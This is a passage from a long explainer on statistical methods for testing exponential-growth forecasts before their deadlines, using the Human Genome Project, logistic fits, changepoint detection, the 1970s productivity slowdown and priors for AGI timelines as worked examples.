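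Although the genome's length was fixed, the planners had to decide what would count as complete. According to *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003 (1998)*, several advisers worried that someone would simply declare the sequence complete when 2003 arrived. The planners defined a complete sequence as one covering the part of human DNA that laboratories could stably copy and sequence with current technology. They set this definition before the result, as a good interim test requires, but it was generous because DNA that the technology could not handle did not count against the project. The numerical goal was firmer, at 95% of the gene-containing part with 99.99% accuracy, and the project delivered 99%.

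The remaining DNA was hard to finish because some regions repeat the same sequence many times, so a short piece could fit in several places. This difficulty had nothing to do with the speed of the machines. Finishing depended on people solving the problems that computers could not, according to a news report in Science (2002). A year before the project ended, the finished share of individual chromosomes ranged from 46% to over 99%. Powledge, in *Human genome project complete*, called the 2003 result "not completely complete".

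*Beyond the Human Genome Project* (Taylor, Eizenga et al., 2024) reports 341 gaps in the gene-rich part of the finished sequence. Later versions still lacked nearly 200 million bases. Researchers didn't fill these in until March 2022, and they added a complete Y chromosome a year later. They needed new machines that could read tens of thousands of bases at a time, and sometimes over a million, so that one read could span a repetitive region.

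The project beat its 2005 deadline by more than five years by the draft standard and by over two and a half years by the agreed definition, but on a literal reading of "complete" it was 16 years late. In 2003 the laboratories had about 93% of all the bases. At a doubling time of 15 months, the other 7% should have taken less than two months, but it took 19 years. The agreed definition is the fair one for judging the forecast, because the planners fixed it in advance. Still, the delay shows that "seven more doublings" predicts the date only if the last part of the work is as easy as the rest.

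### A success chosen afterwards

Kurzweil picked a success, but many other large projects of the time also had target dates, and Collins and colleagues list some of them to compare costs. The Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator, was due in 1999, but Congress cancelled it in 1993. NASA was also due to complete Space Station Freedom in 1999 and never built it in that form. Those schedules did not rest on exponential growth, so they are not evidence about doubling forecasts in particular, but they show that people who want an example of a sceptic proved wrong can choose from many projects and leave out the ones that failed.

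Choosing an example because it succeeded makes it weak evidence that such forecasts are reliable. If there are 30 well-known forecasts of exponential progress, each with an independent one in ten chance of coming true, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%. If each has an even chance, it is nearly 100%. The existence of a success story therefore favours an even chance over a one in ten chance by a likelihood ratio of only 1.04. If someone had drawn the genome project at random from the list in 1990, its success would have given a ratio of 5. Finding out how often such forecasts come true would require a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, with the failures counted as carefully as the successes.

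## Curves that look alike early on

The planners of the genome project knew where their growth would stop. Most forecasters don't know the ceiling of the quantity they are tracking, or whether there is one nearby, so they try to infer it from the data. This rarely works early in a trend, because a curve that will soon flatten, one that will keep doubling and one that will grow even faster can all fit the same measurements.

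### Growth towards a ceiling

The usual model is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that begins almost exponentially and flattens towards a ceiling. It assumes that growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and p = N/K the share reached, then

growth rate = r × (1 − p)

In logistic growth, a quantity's percentage growth rate is 10% lower than at the start when the quantity reaches 10% of its ceiling, and half the starting rate when it reaches 50%.

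The level falls behind by the same fraction. The formula for the curve is N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the time at which N reaches half of K. Long before t₀ the curve is almost identical to the exponential E(t) = K × e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives

N/E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t₀))) = 1 − p

so a logistic curve at 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the matching exponential. At 50% it is half as high, which puts it one full doubling behind. In between, the exponential grows from K/9 to K, which takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2, of the initial doubling times.

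In the bus example, the target of 1,280 was half the fleet, so the fleet has 2,560 buses and the number of electric ones cannot go higher. If growth follows a logistic curve towards that ceiling, the January counts compare with the forecast like this:

| January | Forecast, doubling every year | Logistic, ceiling 2,560 | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20 | 20 | 0.8% |
| 2030 | 80 | 78 | 3% |
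| 2031 | 160 | 151 | 6% |
| 2032 | 320 | 285 | 11% |
| 2033 | 640 | 514 | 20% |
| 2034 | 1,280 | 856 | 33% |

The forecaster allowed a margin of a factor of 1.5, so the lowest acceptable count for January 2034 is 853. Even then, a count on the logistic curve would be within the margin, although it is a third below the forecast.

More careful counting is of limited help in telling the curves apart, because nobody knows the exponential's rate exactly. An exponential that doubles every 12.4 months instead of every 12 comes within 3% of all six logistic counts from 2027 to 2032. A straight line fitted to those counts on a logarithmic chart would show a slightly slower trend and no sign of a ceiling.

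The growth-rate formula also explains why early estimates of a ceiling are poor. If g is the current growth rate, rearranging gives K = N / (1 − g/r). If the measured slowdown in growth is 5%, with a possible error of four percentage points either way, the ceiling could be anywhere from 11 to 100 times the current level. At a 50% slowdown, the same error puts the ceiling between 1.9 and 2.2 times the current level.

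### Growth that speeds up

Superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, is just as hard to recognise at first. If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the times form a geometric series, and infinitely many doublings would take only 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months. The timeline model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, used the same 10% in some of its simulations. The blogger titotal criticised that model at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

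The first n doublings take 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, so three of them take 16.3 months, against 18 for a plain exponential. The level after t months is N₀ × (1 − t/60)^(−6.58), which gives these multiples of the starting level:

| Months | Doubling every 6 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 18 | 8 | 10.4 |
| 24 | 16 | 29 |
| 36 | 64 | 415 |
| 48 | 256 | about 40,000 |

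A measurement with a margin like the bus forecaster's could not rule out the plain exponential until about month 21. As with the logistic curve, an observer who may adjust the exponential's rate will have more trouble telling the two curves apart. A plain exponential that doubles every 5.4 months stays within 9% of the accelerating curve during the first three doublings. After 60 months it has grown about 2,000-fold, while the accelerating curve has become infinite.

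*Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) compares an exponential with a power law that becomes infinite at a finite date. Fitted to measurements from 1959 to 2009, the two curves were "almost undistinguishable", although the power law became infinite in 2132. The same power law fitted to the years 1850 to 1954 had given 2304, so the supposed date moved by 172 years while the fit remained about as good as the exponential's. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* reports that direct fits to its short, noisy series produced many solutions whose errors differed by only a few per cent. Its remedy is to choose the date first and then check whether the data fall on a straight line on suitable logarithmic axes. This seems a fair way to test a proposed date but a weak way to find one.

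No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail before month 60. Superexponential growth does not always lead to infinity in finite time, however. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies equations in which the speed of growth depends on the level A. Growth is exponential if the speed is proportional to A, but A becomes infinite in finite time if the speed is proportional to A raised to any fixed power above 1. The example above has a power of about 1.15. Between these cases is a narrow zone of equations whose solutions outgrow every exponential but remain finite at every date. If early data cannot distinguish a power of 1 from 1.15, they also cannot show whether a curve lies in that zone.

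### What happened when researchers fitted the curves

Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes structural identifiability, or whether perfect data would determine a parameter, from practical identifiability, or how well the available data determine it. A logistic ceiling is structurally identifiable, since noise-free measurements of even a short stretch of the curve would reveal it, but noisy early data determine it poorly. In the logistic example in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), the ceiling remains identifiable from early and middle data, but its confidence region is extremely wide.

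*Fractional Order or False Memory* (2026) works out a related case for epidemic models that differ in how strongly the past affects present growth. Early on, the number of infections in each model is an exponential, determined by a growth rate and a size, plus a remainder that shrinks with time. Two models with the same growth rate and size differ only in their remainders, so they are hard to tell apart from early case counts.

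Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis estimated the uncertainty in logistic fits by generating data from known S-curves, adding random noise and fitting about 35,000 curves. Their 1994 study, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, gives the rule of thumb that data covering at least half the curve, with errors below 10% on each point, fix the ceiling to within 20%, with 90% confidence. Debecker and Modis (2020), in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, recall that among fits to only the first fifth of the curve, a growth parameter 10% lower could go with a ceiling up to twice as high. They also concede that, under their rule, a forecast of the ceiling becomes less interesting as it becomes more accurate.

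Karami and colleagues found much the same pattern with newer methods. They simulated epidemics with a known final size of 20,000 cases, fitted the model to longer and longer stretches of data, and repeated each setting 500 times. The data constrained the final size less than any other parameter. With noisy data, the uncertainty about it could even grow as the curve began to slow, and it fell sharply only when the data ran past the peak in new cases, which comes at half the ceiling in a logistic curve. With short stretches of noisy data, even some narrow confidence intervals missed the true value.

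Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow. He corrects for this by making several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, "all this within reason". Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He correctly replied that the error was within the range his tables allowed, but choosing among fits by judgment makes a forecast harder for others to test.

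*Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) gives a small example of the same bias. It tracks growth in simulated systems that discover equations. Over a full run of 500 steps, a curve with a ceiling fitted better than one without. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 100 steps, the curve with a ceiling flattened too soon, and the one without predicted the remaining steps better.

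Slowing growth need not mean that a ceiling is near, either. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) conclude that no one can forecast the turning point of an epidemic that is still spreading. They extended a standard epidemic model so that people could enter and leave lockdown, and fitted it to Spain's active COVID-19 cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model fitted the past data closely, but its 95% range for the future ran from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially. It gave the existing lockdown only a 26% chance of producing a peak. Because Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, the peak in cases around 18 April cannot show whether that estimate was right.

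One study forecast the course of Spain's epidemic when the curve was already bending. In its model, a lockdown moves the epidemic from one exponential rate to another, and the new rate may be negative or lower but still positive. The curve bends in both cases. To test whether bad data were the problem, the researchers generated complete, error-free data from settings under which the lockdown fails, and fitted the model to the growing phase. The possible futures still spread widely, and 3% of them showed the lockdown succeeding. The uncertainty was worst where a lockdown was close to the threshold between success and failure, though the researchers allow that short-term predictions can be reliable. The result is a reason to distrust a precise date for a turning point, but not to dismiss every forecast of growth.

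### Errors that accumulate

The margin in the bus example stays the same size every year. That works for counting errors, since a miscount in 2029 doesn't affect the count in 2030. But many disturbances have lasting effects. If a supplier goes bankrupt, the fleet may stay smaller than planned for years, and later growth starts from the smaller number.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model technology costs in this second way, as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock that is never undone. A forecaster who estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead makes an average squared error proportional to

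τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from shocks that will accumulate over the forecast period, which past data cannot remove. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated rate, which the forecaster multiplies by the number of years projected. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data extend back, and beyond that the error in the rate dominates. With five yearly changes, a forecast 20 years ahead has a typical error about nine times as large as a forecast one year ahead.

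A test of the formula covered 53 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to polyester fibre and Japanese beer. For every year with enough history, the test used only the data up to that year, estimated the rate from the previous five changes and forecast all the later costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks that partly carry over into the following year would explain the difference, and a version of the model that included such shocks fitted well.

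They used this version to forecast the price of solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. The central forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents per watt, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to $1.13. They put the chance of no improvement by 2030 at about 5%.

These ranges allow for some trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks separately, but the historical costs contain several, which contribute to the measured errors. The sample may still understate the risk, because they kept only technologies whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole record. They dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, which a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known would become more expensive.

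They found that technologies that improved faster also had noisier progress, which makes interim tests harder. The typical yearly shock was about three-quarters as large as the yearly improvement, and for DNA sequencing the two were about equal. With the typical level of noise, a technology improving at half the forecast rate would take about nine years to fall, on average, two standard errors short of the forecast. If improvement had stopped, two or three years would be enough. Both waits would be longer if shocks carried over from one year to the next.

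### Slower rates, distant ceilings and causes

Early data can therefore reveal a much slower growth rate, quickly if the errors are miscounts and more slowly if they accumulate, but they barely distinguish exponential growth from growth with a distant ceiling. Suppose the number of electric buses actually doubles every eighteen months, and the counts for 2028, 2029 and 2030 fall exactly on that line. If the errors are independent and have the margin the forecaster stated, the three counts together are about 6,000 times as probable under the slower growth as under the forecast. If the counts instead fall exactly on the logistic curve with its ceiling at 2,560, the likelihood ratio in favour of the ceiling is 1.01 in 2030, 1.2 in 2032 and about 2 in 2033. It reaches 14 only in January 2034, when the forecast total is due.

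Whether this matters depends on where the target is. If the target is a fraction p of the ceiling, a logistic curve reaches it log₂(1/(1 − p)) initial doubling times later than the matching exponential. The delay for a target at 10% of the ceiling is 0.15 doubling times, which few forecasters would notice. It is one doubling time at 50% of the ceiling and 3.3 at 90%, and the logistic curve never reaches a target above the ceiling. The forecaster only needs to know whether the ceiling is well above the target, but can't determine even that from early counts.

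The bus forecaster can tell which curve applies by asking how many buses the city has. Modis similarly wants anyone who fits an S-curve to have a reason to expect one besides a good fit, such as something that multiplies while competing for a limited resource. His Microsoft example shows how much the forecast depends on identifying that resource. In 2007 he fitted one curve to the company's quarterly revenue and another to its total revenue since its founding, and got very different forecasts. He preferred the second because he thought Microsoft might already have filled half its niche. Microsoft's yearly revenue has since grown several-fold, even after inflation.

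*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on this mistake, collects other cases in which forecasters announced a ceiling too soon. United Nations forecasters kept expecting falling birth rates to level off, and official solar forecasters kept expecting installation to slow. The same dispute now extends to AI capabilities. The essay argues that although growth has to stop eventually, sceptics should explain why it would stop now, preferably from an understanding of the process. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can forecast an epidemic better than someone who has only the case counts. Air-speed records rose through propellers, turbojets and ramjets, and an engineer could have worked out the limit of each. Whether a faster successor would follow depended partly on who would pay for it.

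If the causes are unknown, the essay falls back on Lindy's law, the rule that a trend should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. In the simplest version, a trend that is t years old has a t/(t + s) chance of surviving another s years, so a seven-year-old trend has a 78% chance of lasting two more. This assumes that the observer found the trend at a random point in its life. But people tend to notice a trend when it looks most impressive, which could well be near its end, so the rule is a starting point that any real knowledge of the causes should override.

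A forecaster who knows the cause of the ceiling can also measure something other than the curve. If the ceiling exists because only some bus routes are short enough for a battery, the city can count the suitable routes that still have diesel buses. It can do this in January 2030, when electric buses are 3% of the fleet and the curve still looks exponential.

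## Bayesian detection of a break in a trend

A forecaster who knows what limits the growth can measure that limit directly, as the city can by counting suitable bus routes. Most forecasters have only the growth data, and must decide whether a disappointing figure means a slower trend or just a bad year. They can use Bayes' theorem to put odds on the two explanations.

### One comparison in full

The project that starts with 0.01% of the genome and has 15 years to finish needs 13.3 doublings. The forecast of steady growth and an on-time finish implies 6.64 doublings after seven and a half years, while the rival hypothesis, a doubling time of 18 months, implies 5. Suppose the project then measures its total and finds 0.45% of the genome, or 5.5 doublings, with a standard error (the typical size of the measurement error) of half a doubling.

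If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of a measurement is proportional to e^(−z²/2), where z is its distance from the predicted value in standard errors.

- Under the forecast, z = (6.64 − 5.5) / 0.5 = 2.29, and e^(−z²/2) is 0.073.
- Under the rival, z = (5.5 − 5) / 0.5 = 1, and e^(−z²/2) is 0.607.

The likelihood ratio is 0.607 / 0.073, or about 8 to 1 in favour of the rival. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. An observer who began by giving the forecast a probability of 75% (odds of 3 to 1 on) should now give it 27% (nearly 3 to 1 against).

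The result depends heavily on the measured total and even more on its standard error. The two hypotheses explain a total of 5.82 doublings equally well, and each tenth of a doubling below that nearly doubles the ratio in the rival's favour. The measured total would favour the rival by nearly 5,000 to 1 if the standard error were a quarter of a doubling, but by only 1.7 to 1 if it were a whole doubling.

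The strength of the evidence also depends on the rival hypothesis. This measurement can favor a rival over the forecast by at most about 14 to 1, and only if the rival predicts exactly 5.5 doublings, which nobody would have named in advance. If the observer predicts only that growth will be slower than forecast, and treats every total from 0 to 6.64 doublings as equally likely, the probability of the measurement must be averaged over all those totals. That average is only 2.6 times the probability under the forecast, and this ratio is the Bayes factor. It is low because the vague rival gives most of its probability to totals far from the measured 5.5, such as one or two doublings. Odds of 3 to 1 on the forecast would fall only to about 1.2 to 1.

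Both hypotheses also assume that the rate has been constant. An observer cannot test this from a single total, as with the project that got stuck at 1%. Testing it requires the yearly figures and a method for finding a trend break at an unknown date.

### Finding a break at an unknown date

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gives a method for estimating the run length, which is the time since the last break. The method keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates these probabilities with each new measurement.

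Suppose a quantity grew by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 doublings in its first four years and by 0.5 doublings in every year after that. An observer has to choose three settings. Here, each year's growth varies around the true rate with a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings, the chance of a break is 5% each year, and any new rate comes from a bell curve centred on one doubling a year with a standard deviation of 0.5.

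1. List the possible run lengths. After four years, the present rate may have held for four years, three, two or one.
2. Split each possibility in two. With a 95% chance the run continues, and with a 5% chance a new one begins.
3. For each possibility, predict the next year's growth using only the data from the current run. A new run has no data yet, so its prediction comes from the bell curve for new rates.
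4. Multiply the probability of each possibility by how probable the observed growth was under it.
5. Rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

The first poor year is about 3.3 times as probable under a new rate as under the old one, which raises the chance of a break at that point from 5% to 14%. Rounded, the probabilities develop like this:

| Poor years so far | No break at all | Break just before the first poor year | Latest break at another time |
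|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | | 6% |
| 1 | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| 2 | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| 3 | 24% | 56% | 20% |
| 4 | 12% | 67% | 22% |

One poor year is weak evidence of a break, even though growth of 0.5 is more than two standard deviations below what the old rate predicted. A new rate could have been almost anything, so a break did not make 0.5 very likely either. The second and third poor years are stronger evidence because by then the new rate can be estimated from the poor years before them, and that estimate predicts them well.

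If the assumed chance of a break is 1% a year instead of 5%, a break becomes more likely than not only after the fourth poor year, instead of the second. Adams and MacKay set this chance through the average interval between breaks. They used 1,000 weeks, about 19 years, for a record of British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962, and 250 measurements for readings from a well drilled through layers of rock. In the drilling data, the most probable run length dropped to zero when the readings changed abruptly. The predicted range for the next reading widened after each drop, because the new run had so little data.

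The method assumes that breaks are sudden, that the new rate does not depend on the old one, and that measurements within a run are independent of each other. Yearly growth figures meet the last condition if each disturbance has a lasting effect on the level, but not if the errors are miscounts, since an overcount this year makes this year's growth look too high and next year's too low. In that case the observer should model the level instead. A logistic curve doesn't fit the assumptions either, because its growth rate falls a little every year without a sudden break.

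If the observer knows both the old and the new rate, the calculation is simpler, because it only has to track the probability that a break has already happened. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule, devised by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, that raises an alarm when that probability passes a threshold. If the chance of a break is the same in every period, no other rule with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay.

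### Classical tests for breaks

Economists have mostly used tests that need no prior probabilities. The simplest, which Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, requires a break date chosen in advance. It fits one trend to the whole series, then separate trends to the periods before and after the date, and checks whether the separate trends reduce the squared errors by more than chance would explain.

Usually nobody knows when the break happened. An observer can try every date and keep the one that gives the largest test statistic, but the largest of many statistics will often be high by chance. Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how large it has to be to count as evidence of a break. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates. Their method finds the set of dates that minimises the total squared error, then tests whether each additional break improves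 the fit enough to justify including it.

These methods look back over a complete sample, according to a survey by Casini and Perron (2018), *Structural Breaks in Time Series*. Most exclude breaks near the beginning or end of the sample, because the theory needs a reasonable amount of data on either side of a break. Observers usually leave out 15% at each end. With quarterly data for the first seven and a half years of a project, that removes more than a year at the end, the period that matters most for an interim test. To see what happens when observers search closer to the end, van Norden (2010) simulated 55 years of monthly data with no break in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*. A test that should have reported a break in 5% of the simulations did so in about 6% when it left out 15% of the data at each end, and in nearly 9% when it left out only 5%.

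The standard theory also assumes that errors don't accumulate as they do in a random walk. This is a serious restriction for technology forecasts, where many shocks do accumulate. A random walk can stay below its old trend for years without any change in the underlying rate, and a test that assumes independent errors may mistake this for a break. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish accumulating shocks from broken trends among the three major innovations of the preceding 15 years. Casini and Perron recommend a later test by Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu for a change in a trend's slope, which is valid whether or not the errors accumulate.

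Tests for a single break can also miss a temporary slowdown. If growth slows and then returns to its old rate, no single date divides the series well, because the periods before and after the slowdown look alike. The Bayesian method handles this pattern better because it allows a break in any year, but its result depends on the probability of a break and the range of new rates that the observer chooses. The classical tests avoid those choices but need more data, which a forecaster in the middle of a project often doesn't have.

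### How long detection takes

How long a break takes to detect depends on its size and on the kind of error. If the rate falls from 1 doubling a year to 0.5, then after t years the quantity is 0.5 × t doublings below the old trend.

First, let the errors be independent miscounts with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and let there be a count every quarter. Assume that the observer knows the old line and the date of the break. The best estimate of the slowdown gives more weight to later counts, where the gap is wider, and its standard error is the standard deviation of one count divided by √(Σtᵢ²), where tᵢ is the time from the break to each count. With m counts a year, the sum is roughly m × t³/3. The slowdown, δ, therefore reaches z standard errors after

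t = (3z²s² / (mδ²))^(1/3)

years, where s is the standard deviation of one count. For z = 2, s = 0.5, m = 4 and δ = 0.5, this is the cube root of 3, or 1.4 years. Counts come only once a quarter, so in practice the sixth one, after a year and a half, is the first to reach two standard errors.

Now let the errors accumulate, with shocks that add up to a standard deviation of half a doubling over one year. After t years, the accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of ω√t, where ω is the figure for one year. The gap δt is z times as large when

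t = (zω / δ)²

which gives (2 × 0.5 / 0.5)² = 4 years. This is the calculation behind the nine-year wait that followed from the typical noise in Farmer and Lafond's technology costs. Counting more often makes no difference here, because the shocks are real changes in the quantity and not mistakes in measuring it. With independent errors, monthly counts would cut the delay from 1.4 years to one.

The next table gives both delays for slowdowns of different sizes, starting from one doubling a year.

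| New rate (doublings a year) | Independent errors, quarterly counts | Accumulating shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 years | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 4 years |
| 0.75 | 2.3 years | 16 years |

If growth stops, the observer finds out within about a year, whether or not the shocks accumulate. If they do accumulate, a one-quarter drop in the growth rate would take longer than the 15-year project to establish.

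These figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, when the expected gap is two standard errors, the observed gap has only an even chance of being that large. A 90% chance requires an expected gap of about 3.3 standard errors, which takes 2 years with independent errors and nearly 11 with accumulating shocks. Second, the observer has to estimate the old rate from earlier data, which are also noisy. With accumulating shocks and T years of earlier data, the delay in the central example becomes 1 / (1/4 − 1/T) years, which is 6.7 years for ten years of earlier data and 20 for five. With four years or fewer, the expected gap never reaches two standard errors, however long the observer waits. This limits tests of recent AI trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* had only about one year of earlier data for one of its measures.

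The observer usually doesn't know the date of the break either, so has to keep checking. Someone who checks each year's growth separately for 15 years, and raises an alarm whenever growth is at least two standard errors below the trend, has a 29% chance of at least one false alarm even if the trend never changes. Statisticians therefore judge a monitoring rule by its average delay in detecting a real break and its average run length to false alarm, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed.

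A widely used rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each year the observer uses the log-likelihood ratio to measure how strongly the new figure supports the slower rate over the old one, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the observer resets it to zero so that good years long ago cannot hide a recent slowdown. The observer raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. With accumulating shocks and a fall from 1 doubling a year to 0.5, a standard approximation puts the average delay before the alarm at about three and a half years if the threshold allows one false alarm every 20 years, and about six years if it allows one a century.

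No rule can avoid this exchange. Xie and colleagues give the limit for very rare false alarms. If α is the rate of false alarms, the shortest possible average delay is about

|log α| / D

where D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average amount by which one new observation raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio after the break. In this example D is 0.5² / (2 × 0.5²) = 0.5 a year, so each halving of the false-alarm rate costs about log 2 / 0.5, or 1.4 years, of extra delay. CUSUM reaches the limit as false alarms become rare, so a cleverer rule would gain little. A forecaster who wants a shorter delay needs less noisy data or a measure that the slowdown affects more strongly.

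The same formulas apply when growth speeds up, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries to detect in AI progress.

### The productivity slowdown of the 1970s

Labour productivity, the output of an hour's work, grew by about 3% a year in the United States until the mid-1960s and by about 1.5% in the 1970s. Economists usually date the slowdown to 1973. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates that forecasters published at the time. The president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated trend growth at 2.8% in early 1970, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. By early 1977 it had lowered its estimate by only about half the eventual amount, and at least one prominent economist was still very optimistic about the trend that year. Edge and colleagues conclude that economists took about five years to appreciate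 the full size of the slowdown.

The delay formula suggests that economists were not especially slow to detect the slowdown. Edge and colleagues report that year-to-year variation in productivity growth had a standard deviation about as large as the slowdown, the same ratio as in the example with a four-year delay. The delay rises to 4.8 years after allowing for the fact that economists had to estimate the old trend from 25 years of earlier data.

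The published estimates also behaved much as a simple updating rule, a version of the Kalman filter, would predict. Each year the rule moves the estimate of trend growth 11.5% of the way towards that year's actual growth, so after a lasting change it takes nearly six years to close half the gap. Moving 22% of the way each year would close the gap faster, but the estimates would then swing much more with every good or bad year than the published ones did. Even the slower rule, using the data available at the time, put trend growth at 1.7% in January 1976, 2.0% a year later and 1.4% in 1980, so in 1977 the slowdown might have seemed to be ending.

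Even in hindsight, a break in a trend can be hard to detect. Edge and colleagues tested productivity growth outside farming from 1948 to 2003 for a single break and got a p-value of about 10%, which most economists would not count as significant. The period probably contained two breaks, since growth returned to nearly 3% in the late 1990s, and single-break tests handle that pattern badly. With farming included, the p-value was about 1%.

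Economists were also slow to recognise that recovery, partly because of the data. Most now think it began in the mid-1990s, but the Council's estimate was still 1.3% in early 1999 and rose to 2.0% within a year. The first official figure for productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7%, which statisticians had revised to 2.5% two years later. The figures published in early 1997 showed no acceleration, so no statistical method could have found it in them.

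Van Norden found the same problem in Canada. Tests on the data available at the time gave strong evidence of a change in early 1999, but that evidence disappeared when the statistics agency revised its output figures in May 2002. In simulations based on the Canadian data, the tests had an even chance of detecting a doubling of trend growth, from 1.4% to 2.8%, within about six quarters, and a rise half that size within about five years. The formula for accumulating shocks gives 1.5 and 5.9 years when applied to the noise in the Canadian figures, so it is a reasonable guide here, although van Norden supplied the tests with the true date of the break, which made detection easier.

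Probabilities from a model can be just as unstable. James Kahn and Robert Rich built a model in which US productivity switches between a high-growth and a low-growth state, and thought it would have detected the change of the 1990s within about six quarters. Van Norden tracked the model's published probability that the economy had been in the low-growth state in one quarter of early 2006. It was well under 10% in September 2006, over 95% in December 2008, and under 60% 15 months later. Each figure was calculated correctly from the data and assumptions of the time. A probability from a model doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong or that the data will be revised, so an observer should be less than 95% confident when such a model gives a probability of 95%.

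### When there is no curve to watch

Some forecasts are about a single event, with no quantity to measure in the meantime. The only evidence before the deadline is that the event hasn't happened yet. How much this counts against the forecast depends on when the forecaster expected the event.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening within 15 years and spreads that chance evenly over the period. If the event hasn't happened after seven and a half years, half of that 50% is ruled out. That leaves 25 percentage points on the event happening by the deadline and 50 on it not happening by then, so the updated probability is 25 / (25 + 50), or one third. If the forecaster had instead put the whole 50% in the last five years, the first seven and a half years would have been certain to pass without the event whether the forecast was right or wrong. The likelihood ratio would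 then be 1, and the probability would stay at 50%.

| Years without the event | Chance spread evenly | Chance all in the last five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 40% | 50% |
| 7.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 25% | 50% |
| 12.5 | 14% | 33% |

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, work out the evenly spread case for someone looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. If L₀ is the initial probability, n the number of drawers and i the number already searched, the chance that the letter is in the desk at all is

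Lᵢ = L₀(n − i) / (n − iL₀)

and the chance that it is in the next drawer is Lᵢ / (n − i). After seven empty drawers, the first chance has fallen from 80% to 33%, while the second has risen from 10% to 33%. Both changes are correct. In the 15-year forecast, similarly, the chance of the event in the coming year starts at 3.3% and reaches 6.3% after 14 years of waiting, by which time the chance that the forecast will come true at all has also fallen to 6.3%. Forecasters who say after a long wait that the event is closer than ever may therefore be right about next year, but they should also have become much less confident about the deadline.

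If a forecast says an event will come late, the absence of the event in the early years is not evidence against the forecast, just as a low level halfway through an exponential project is not evidence against exponential growth. This defence is legitimate if the forecaster predicted the late timing at the start. A forecaster who first spread the probability evenly over the period, and says in year eight that the event was always going to come late, has made a new forecast and should be judged on both. A forecast of a late event can still fail before its deadline, but only if the event comes early, in year three for example.

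People have used this kind of reasoning to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. The report considers how probable future AGI should seem to someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much research and computing power went into the field each year and that nobody had yet built AGI.

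Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* explains the calculation as a generalisation of Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of success after a run of failures. The forecaster chooses a probability of success in the first year and a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. In the simplest version, with one virtual success, a first-year chance of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 150 after 50 failed years. The forecaster also chooses a start time, and failures before it don't count. If only the last ten of those 50 years count, the chance falls only to 1 in 110. Someone who thinks AGI was impossible before computers reached a certain power can reasonably ignore the earlier failures, but the start time then determines how much the record can count against the forecast.

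### Refuting a forecast and updating on it

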